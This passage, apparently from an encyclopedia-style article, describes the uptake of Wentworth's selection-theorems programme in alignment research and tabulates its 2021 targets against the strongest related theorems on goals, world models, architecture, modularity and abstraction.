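Wentworth had expected the programme to suit many researchers working in parallel, since they could start without reading most of the literature on alignment. The main groups to take it up directly were the two AI Safety Camp teams, one on modularity and one on agent structure, and Altair's research group Dovetail, all of them small.

Other researchers had results that fitted the description of a selection theorem, though they had not set out to produce one. In the comments on the founding post, Linda Linsefors mentioned a 2021 paper on learning algorithms that she wrote with Caspar Oesterheld, Joar Skalse and James Bell. Wentworth called it "definitely a selection theorem". Unlike most known examples, it analyses a learning process instead of starting from an agent that already performs well.

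The clearest example of academic uptake is Nayebi's paper, which has "selection theorems" in its title and appeared at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in August 2026. It addresses whether one can recover a world model from an agent that doesn't see the full state of its environment, a question earlier academic work left open. Nayebi thus connected Wentworth's term to existing research, whose results other academics can use whether or not they share Wentworth's plans for alignment.

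### The 2021 targets and the results

The table compares the programme's main targets with the strongest relevant theorem for each. The choice of theorem is a matter of judgement, and some of the theorems are older than the programme.

| Target in 2021 | Best theorem | Selection process or optimum | Kind of conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Goals:** what kind of thing they are, and what they are about | Complete class theorem: an undominated policy is the best one for some set of probabilities | Optimum: undominated policies | Behavioural |
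| **World models:** whether agents have them, and how they match the world | Nayebi: low average regret requires an agent to predict well and remember certain differences | Neither: agents with low regret, however they arose | Mostly behavioural, with limits on what an assumed memory can merge |
| **Architecture:** whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like parts | None: Altair's team outlined the form a theorem might take | Neither yet | Structural, if someone proves it |
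| **Modularity:** when selection produces separate parts | Kashtan and colleagues (2009): goals that vary in parts lead quickly to modular solutions | Process: a simplified model of evolution | Structural, within that model |
| **Abstraction:** whether different minds use the same concepts | Wentworth and Lorell: one agent's natural latent is a function of another agent's latent | Neither: agents that already make the same predictions | About information, not how a mind stores it |

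Only the modularity result derives a structural conclusion from a selection process, and it predates the programme by twelve years and applies to one solvable model. The clearest advance since 2021 is on world models, where Nayebi's theorems do not require the agent to be optimal, as the Gooder Regulator theorem did. On architecture, researchers still lack a definition of agent structure precise enough to use in a proof.
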